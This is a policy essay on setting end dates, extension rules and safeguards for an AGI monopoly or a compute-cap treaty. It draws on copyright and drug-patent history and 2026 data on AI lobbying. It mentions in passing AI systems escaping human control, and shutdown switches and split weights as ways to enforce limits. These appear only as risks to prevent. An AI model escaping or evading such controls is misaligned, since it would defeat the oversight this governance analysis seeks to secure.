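Finke combines an end date with conditions that the parties would settle later. In the example, China and the members of NATO sign a five-year agreement that caps the computing power used to train an AI. During those five years, a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the cap. Its conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories accepted the conditions, the cap would rise in steps as developers and governments met them, so restrictions could last well beyond five years. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

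A signatory could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because a country outside the agreement might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months.

Finke acknowledges the weaknesses of a fixed date. It is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but the danger may not have passed when the date arrives. Developers who expected the cap to end could spend its last years preparing to expand immediately afterward. The date would also give interested parties an obvious time to press governments for or against renewal. Copyright owners likewise had the most reason to lobby when their terms were about to expire.

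Replacing the end date with a safety condition would not remove that pressure. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy any condition on paper, whatever its purpose, and warns that others might spend money to keep the limits in place after AI development had become safe. Lobbyists would no longer have a single deadline to focus on, but they could at any time lobby whoever decides whether the condition has been met.

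In earlier treaties, the wording of the extension clause affected how long the treaty lasted. New START, a nuclear arms agreement between the United States and Russia, ran for ten years and could be extended by at most five. The two countries used all five, though Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five countries as nuclear powers, had an initial term of 25 years. It let members choose between a further fixed period and an indefinite extension, and in 1995 they chose the indefinite extension, which also removed the end date from the five countries' special status.

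A limit on computing can weaken long before it expires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a training run at the cap could achieve what would have taken

3^5 = 243

times as much computing at the start. A cap of 10^24 operations would then allow systems that would originally have needed about 2.4 × 10^26. The effective term of such a limit could therefore be much shorter than its nominal term, the reverse of what happened with Humira. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms for this reason, while Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the cap over time. Under Forethought's draft, the project itself could adjust the threshold above which outsiders need its approval, so it would have a say in how much the monopoly covered as well as how long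 it lasted.

### What happens if the parties disagree

When an end date approaches, what happens if the parties deadlock may matter more than the date itself, because a side that prefers that outcome can get it by refusing to agree to anything.

| Proposal | Planned end | Likely result of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | None | The monopoly continues |
| Forethought | A replacement within five years of AGI or in 2045 | The draft is unclear, but the monopoly probably continues |
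| Scher and colleagues | When safety conditions are met | The halt continues |
| Finke | Five years, or seven with an extension, unless the parties accept conditions for raising the cap | The cap lapses |

Under Finke's plan, those who want more time have to win agreement for it. This rule is sensible for a monopoly, whose holder benefits from every extra year. It is riskier for a safety limit, because a single government could end the limit by refusing an extension while the danger remained. A treaty could treat the two separately, as Microsoft and OpenAI eventually did with access and exclusivity. One developer's exclusive right could lapse on a fixed date, while limits on dangerous training continued for everyone until the parties agreed to lift them.

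Ending a general halt could also create a new monopoly. Scher and colleagues list a global AI project among the possible conditions for lifting restrictions. Finke considers the same idea and assumes that all other developers would stay under the original limits. The parties would then have to decide when the project's monopoly should end, and by then the project might be more powerful than any single government that created it.

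## How an exclusive AGI developer could lengthen its term

A project with a monopoly on AGI would have the same reasons as a drug company to extend its term, and it could adapt most of the drug company's methods. Nobody has held such a monopoly, so the pairings in the table are inferences from copyright and drug law. The last column notes any evidence from AI that supports part of an inference.

| Earlier practice | What an AGI developer could do | Clause that would answer it | Support from AI |
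|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright extension acts | Seek an amendment shortly before expiry | No extension for the current holder, or a vote in which it has no part | Finke expects lobbying over renewal |
| Patent term restoration | Stop the clock during safety reviews | One capped credit for delay | None |
| Secondary patents | Claim a fresh term for each model generation | One expiry date for all related rights | None |
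| Product switching | Move users to a new version before rivals enter | Customers may leave at expiry and take their data | None |
| Regulatory exclusivity | Keep safety evidence from entrants | Shared safety evidence, for a fee | None |
| Payments to rivals | Give would-be rivals equity or computing power | No benefit that depends on staying out after expiry | Forethought would reward countries that stay out during the term |
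| OpenAI's right to declare AGI | Delay the declaration that starts the countdown | An independent panel and a latest date | Microsoft reportedly feared the opposite, an early declaration |

### What one more year is worth

Suppose a developer has an exclusive right for five years, earns 1 unit of revenue in the first year and doubles its revenue every year. The five years bring in

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31

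units. A sixth year would bring in 32, more than the whole original term. At a discount rate of 7%, and seen from the start of the term, the sixth year is still worth about nine tenths as much as the first five together. The table shows how much this depends on growth.

| Yearly growth in revenue | Years 1–5 together | Year 6 | Year 6 compared with years 1–5 | The same, discounted at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
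| None | 5 | 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 13.2 | 7.6 | 58% | 49% |
| 100% | 31 | 32 | 103% | 91% |

AI revenue has recently grown about this fast. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the American AI market made about $41 billion in 2025 and had already passed $100 billion in 2026 by some measures. The two figures may not count the same things, and growth this fast won't last forever. Costs would also grow, so the extra profit would be smaller than the extra revenue. But even at 50% annual growth, a sixth year would add about half the value of the original term.

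An author who promises at the outset never to seek a longer copyright gives up almost nothing, because the extra years are far away. But an AGI developer that made the same promise would give up something worth nearly as much as its whole term, so it would probably resist from the start. The start is still the best time for governments to insist on the promise, because the developer then needs their permission and does not yet have AGI.

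Short delays would also be valuable. In the sixth year, an average month brings in 2.7 units, almost as much as the first two years combined.

### Votes on an extension

The holder's simplest course would be to ask for an amendment extending its term in the last year or two before it expires. It could argue persuasively that ending its monopoly would let a foreign rival catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces how companies and officials already use the rivalry between the United States and China to argue against safety rules. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

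A treaty could forbid any extension for the current holder, as Justice Stevens would have done for copyright. This would make an extension harder but not impossible, since the parties can amend the treaty if they all agree.

The alternative is to allow an extension only by a vote that excludes the holder. Under Forethought's plan, it would be difficult to say who counts as the holder. The project's members and every other country that obeyed its limits would share the profits, so if everyone with a share abstained, nobody could vote.

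A better test would compare each country's share of the profits with its share of the purchases. Suppose another year of monopoly earns the project an extra $100 billion, all from higher prices. A country with 2% of the profits gains $2 billion. If its people and companies make 5% of the purchases, they pay $5 billion more, so the country loses $3 billion overall. The United States, with 52% of the equity, would gain if it made less than 52% of the purchases.

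A treaty could therefore let only countries that would lose money from an extension vote on it. They might still support an extension if they thought a longer monopoly was safer, and their support would be good evidence that the safety case was sound. This rule doesn't account for military and political advantages, which might matter more to some governments than money.

### Credit for safety reviews

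A regulator could hold up an AI model at several points. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system based mainly on how American regulators approve aircraft designs. A developer would need permission to train any model above a high computing threshold. During training, the regulator and the developer would draw up requirements and plan an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and could release the model only if it met every requirement.

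The proposal is about ordinary developers and does not discuss extra time. But a developer with a fixed exclusive term would have an obvious reason to ask that time spent under review not count toward that term. Three eight-month reviews would then extend a five-year monopoly to seven years.

An AGI developer's claim to extra time for regulatory review would usually be weaker than a drug company's, because a new drug earns nothing before approval, while an AI developer could keep selling its existing models during the review. If a review did stop all sales for the second year, the value of a year's credit would depend on whether the market kept growing in the meantime.

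| | Revenue by year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 31 |
| Review postpones all growth by a year, with credit | 1, 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 31 |
| Market keeps growing during the review, with credit | 1, 0, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 61 |

In the second row, the credit restores exactly what the developer lost. In the third, it nearly doubles the developer's income because it replaces an early year of low income with a later year of high income.

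Refusing to extend the term at all for time spent paused would reduce safety by discouraging pauses. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. If the term keeps running during a pause, a developer with one year left loses a quarter of its remaining exclusive time by pausing for three months.

A single credit, capped at perhaps six months, would be a reasonable compromise. It should cover only time when the regulator barred the developer from selling, and exclude any delay the developer caused. Rivals would then know the latest possible end date from the start. Governments could also pay the developer for longer pauses instead of extending the term further.

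### New models and existing users

If a treaty gave the developer an exclusive right in each model it built, every new generation could start a new term, as every secondary patent does. With five-year terms, a developer that built a new generation each year would always have a model with at least four years of protection left. The published proposals avoid this because they ban outsiders from frontier training rather than protecting particular models.

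Other rights could outlast that ban. Forethought's draft treaty gives the project ownership of the intellectual property in its work, including its models, with no end date. Much of that property would probably be trade secrets, which their owner never has to publish. Competitors might therefore gain the legal right to build AGI but have to rediscover how.

One expiry date should cover the project's patents, its exclusive contracts for chips, the ban on outside training, and restrictions on where the project's staff may work next, such as those Hausenloy and colleagues propose. Secrets need different treatment, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model would give it to everyone, including criminals. The project could instead be required to license its secrets to developers approved by a regulator.

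The developer could also tie customers to its newest version before rivals arrived. A company whose AI system holds its records, runs its software and has learned its procedures would find it much harder to change supplier than a patient would to change pills. In its last protected year, the developer might offer discounts for long contracts.

In the Namenda case, the court made the company keep selling the old version. That remedy would probably do little against an AGI developer, since Teva kept daily Copaxone on sale and still held most of its market. Keeping an old AI model in service could also be unsafe if attackers had learned its weaknesses. It would be more useful to let customers end their contracts without penalty once the monopoly expired, and to make the developer give them their data in a form that other systems can use. A ban on launching new versions late in the term would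 go too far, because a new AI model is likely to be a bigger improvement than Namenda's once-daily capsule was.

### Safety evidence that entrants cannot match

By the end of its term, the exclusive developer would have years of safety evidence on systems that nobody else was allowed to build. A regulator might reasonably want similar evidence from an entrant. If it required two years of monitored use, a rival that trained its model the day after a five-year monopoly ended could not sell it freely until at least seven years after the monopoly began.

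A generic drug maker can rely on the original trials because it copies the same drug. A rival's AI model would be a different system, and tests on one model cannot show that another is safe. But the testing methods, records of past failures and techniques for preventing them would still be useful to the rival.

The developer could deposit this material with the regulator, and approved entrants could use it for a fee. If the developer and an entrant couldn't agree on the fee, an arbitrator could set it, as American pesticide law provides. Some of the material would need protection, because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might help someone make one. *Certified Safe* recommends strong security for the regulator's information and staff, partly to protect competition between developers.

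### Equity and chips for would-be rivals

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries whose AI regulation passes international inspection should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Forethought proposes offering equity, access to the project's models and AI-related trade to countries that agree not to train their own frontier models. Countries that refused would also lose AI-related trade.

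These offers resemble Solvay's payments to the makers of generic AndroGel, since both give a possible competitor something valuable for staying out. But the AI proposals are public, and their purpose is to stop dangerous training. During the agreed term, such benefits may persuade countries to join.

After the monopoly expired, a country that relied on the project for chips might not dare to compete with it, even though the treaty allowed it to. Equity would also weaken the incentive to compete, because a company that owned 10% of the project would lose some of its own income each time it took a customer from the project. A treaty could make the benefits depend on obeying safety rules, and forbid any condition that required recipients to stay out of the market after expiry or vote for an extension. It could also require companies to sell their shares in the project before entering the market.

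### Who decides that AGI exists

Under Forethought's draft, the project would gain from a late declaration of AGI. The five years allowed for making permanent arrangements are meant to start when the project builds AGI, but if it did so in 2032 and the expert committee recognised this only in 2036, the deadline would move from 2037 to 2041. If the committee never recognised it, the deadline would be the fixed year, 2045, eight years later than it should have been. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, because declaring AGI early would have ended Microsoft's licence.

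The draft's definition of AGI is so demanding that such a delay would be easy to defend. The experts would need the project's own cost figures to judge whether its AI was cheaper than human workers, and they might not know about its unreleased systems.

The solution is a panel that the developer neither appoints nor pays and that has the right to test unreleased systems. If the developer refused access, the panel could treat AGI as already built. The latest date also needs to be much earlier than 2045 to have much effect. For a project that began in 2028, setting that date ten years after the start would cap the delay in this example at one year.

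Other triggers can be manipulated too. Finke points out that if limits on AI ended after a period without accidents or misuse, someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. If the limits ended only once a particular country had joined a global project, that country could prolong them by refusing to join.

### Preparing before the term ends

Bolar could not test its generic until Roche's patent had expired, and Congress changed the law because such waiting lengthens a monopoly. The same problem would be much larger for AGI. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction of a very large frontier data centre takes 12 months, though one facility took only about four. Belfield says the most capable systems take months to train. If a rival could start nothing before expiry, and then needed 12 months to build a data centre, four to train a system and six for a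 safety review, a five-year monopoly would last six years and ten months. If revenue doubled every year, the extra 22 months would earn nearly three times as much as the five years the treaty had granted.

But the drug industry's solution doesn't carry over directly. Bolar's test capsules were no danger to the public, whereas a newly trained frontier model may be what the monopoly was meant to prevent, even if its owner never sells it. Thieves could copy it, or the company could use it internally, which *Certified Safe* treats as a main difficulty in enforcing any approval system. A general right to train before the monopoly expires would leave the holder with a monopoly on sales but remove the safety benefit.

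A treaty could allow the less dangerous steps early and control the rest.

| What rivals may do before expiry | Wait after expiry | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 months | A much longer monopoly |
| Build data centres, hire staff and study safety | 10 months | Rivals could start illegal training quickly |
| Also train one approved model under supervision | 6 months | Theft or secret use of the model |
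| Also complete the safety review | None | The same, for longer |

The preparation in the second row looks like the best starting point because it removes more than half the delay without creating a frontier model, and inspectors can find a large data centre and monitor its chips. Training under supervision might be acceptable in the last few months if the regulator kept the weights until expiry. The EU similarly lets generic makers stockpile medicines shortly before protection ends.

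Forethought's draft already has a partial exception that lets members train models using more than 10^27 operations if the project approves and inspectors can confirm that the model will not be able to do much AI research by itself. This would let others gain some experience during the monopoly. But future competitors would need permission from the project, which holds the monopoly, so an independent regulator should make that decision instead.

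Alternatively, the holder could be required to let approved companies sell services based on its existing models from the day the monopoly ended. Customers would get some choice immediately, without anyone having to train a new frontier model. However, the holder would remain the only developer, so this could only be a temporary measure.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Drug prices fall soon after a patent ends because generic makers can copy a pill cheaply, but few organisations could afford to copy a frontier AI developer. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of power and total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Many steps in making the chips have only one to three suppliers. Even with no legal barrier left, the holder might therefore face no serious competitor for years, just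 as generics of some drugs came late.

Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which suggests that an AI lead can disappear quickly. But both countries were free to train frontier models at the time. Rivals that had spent five years under a ban would start much further behind, and the holder might be using AGI to speed up its own research.

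A drug company also cannot defy the courts that end its patent, but a global AI project might become too powerful for the governments that created it to enforce an expiry clause. The shutdown switches and divided weights in Forethought's plan, meant mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project, could also enforce the end date. For example, the weights could stay locked after that date until two thirds of the founders agreed to new terms. A holder that had already copied the weights elsewhere could evade the lock, so the controls would have to be in place before it built AGI.

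Safety is the most important difference between an AGI monopoly and a copyright or patent. Longer protection for a book or a medicine mostly moves money from buyers to owners, whereas ending an AGI monopoly too early could let several developers rush ahead with systems that none of them can control. An absolute ban on extension, though sensible for copyright, could therefore be disastrous for AGI if it also ended the limits on dangerous training.

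The governments could allow for real emergencies by granting a single short extension during which the developer earns no profit. The developer would lower its prices until its revenue only covered its costs. A developer that asked for more time on these terms could not be doing it for the money. It could still want the power of being the only one with AGI, so others would have to decide whether to grant the extension.

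### How much political influence AI companies have

Nobody is yet lobbying to extend an AGI monopoly, but AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter rules on political money, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and industry leaders before the 2026 US midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

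The best-known of these networks, Leading the Future, did badly. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wants light regulation under one national law. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it started with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Its largest spending on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories.

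Supporters of stronger safety rules spent more than the industry's side. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from the industry's side. (Stan gives a total of $79 million, from a different tracker.) The safety side's spending did not always succeed either. Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

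Claims of electoral success also need care. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that a cryptocurrency network could report winning about 92% of its races because it had backed the favourite in most of them. It won only 10 of the 18 competitive races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election.

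These results are only weak evidence that AI money has little influence, because Democrats won by wide margins and most Republicans whom either AI camp supported in close races lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests, but expects members of Congress to fear the industry's campaign groups less. He also thinks a strong AI law has become much more likely.

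Holders of copyrights and patents, though, gained extra years through short clauses in large bills, some of which passed without a recorded vote, and rarely needed to win elections. Lobbying for a clause is cheap compared with an election campaign, and AI companies are doing more of it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) calls their combined $3.17 million for the second quarter a record. Older companies still spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, although Meta also lobbies on much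 besides AI.

Researchers disagree about how much companies can influence the rules that regulators write. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that large technology companies are likely to shape laws about new technology in their own favour, because they gain a lot from such laws while the losses are spread across everyone else. He gives this as a reason to rely on general law instead. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one possible channel of influence by analysing 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests related to AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. It could not observe private meetings, where a company might have more influence.

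An exclusive developer would be in a stronger position than any of these companies. Regulators could study frontier AI only with its help. It would also face fewer rich opponents than today's AI companies, which disagree about regulation and finance opposing campaigns. Would-be AGI developers could resist an extension, as restaurants resisted the longer copyright term, unless they had gone out of business or owned shares in the monopoly.

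### Whether a fixed end date would restart the race

The case against a fixed end date is that it could bring back the race the monopoly was meant to stop. As the date approached, other developers would gather chips and staff so they could start training on that date. The holder would expect this and try to get as far ahead as possible before then. It would have less reason to pause in its last year than at any time before, even though its systems would be at their most powerful. After the monopoly ended, several developers would be training at once, and each would fear losing the race if it was cautious.

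Part of this objection disappears if the exclusivity ends but developers still need approval for each frontier training run. The regulator could admit them one at a time, and a company that could not start without permission would gain less by rushing. Belfield and *Certified Safe* both describe approval systems that could continue after a monopoly, though neither system was designed for that purpose.

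An open-ended monopoly could also lead to a race, because governments that expected permanent exclusion would have more reason to build AGI in secret, steal the project's models or leave the treaty. Forethought worries that outsiders might do such things and wants to discourage them by sharing the benefits. A date on which outsiders may apply to enter would give them another reason to wait.

The objection remains strong if no effective approval system exists when the monopoly is due to expire. Competing developers might also press the regulator to approve their models faster, which a single developer has less need to do. Governments should therefore set up the regulator at the start of the monopoly and have it practice by approving the holder's training runs. If the regulator was still not ready near the end, the short extension without profit would give it more time, and the holder would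 gain no revenue from the delay.
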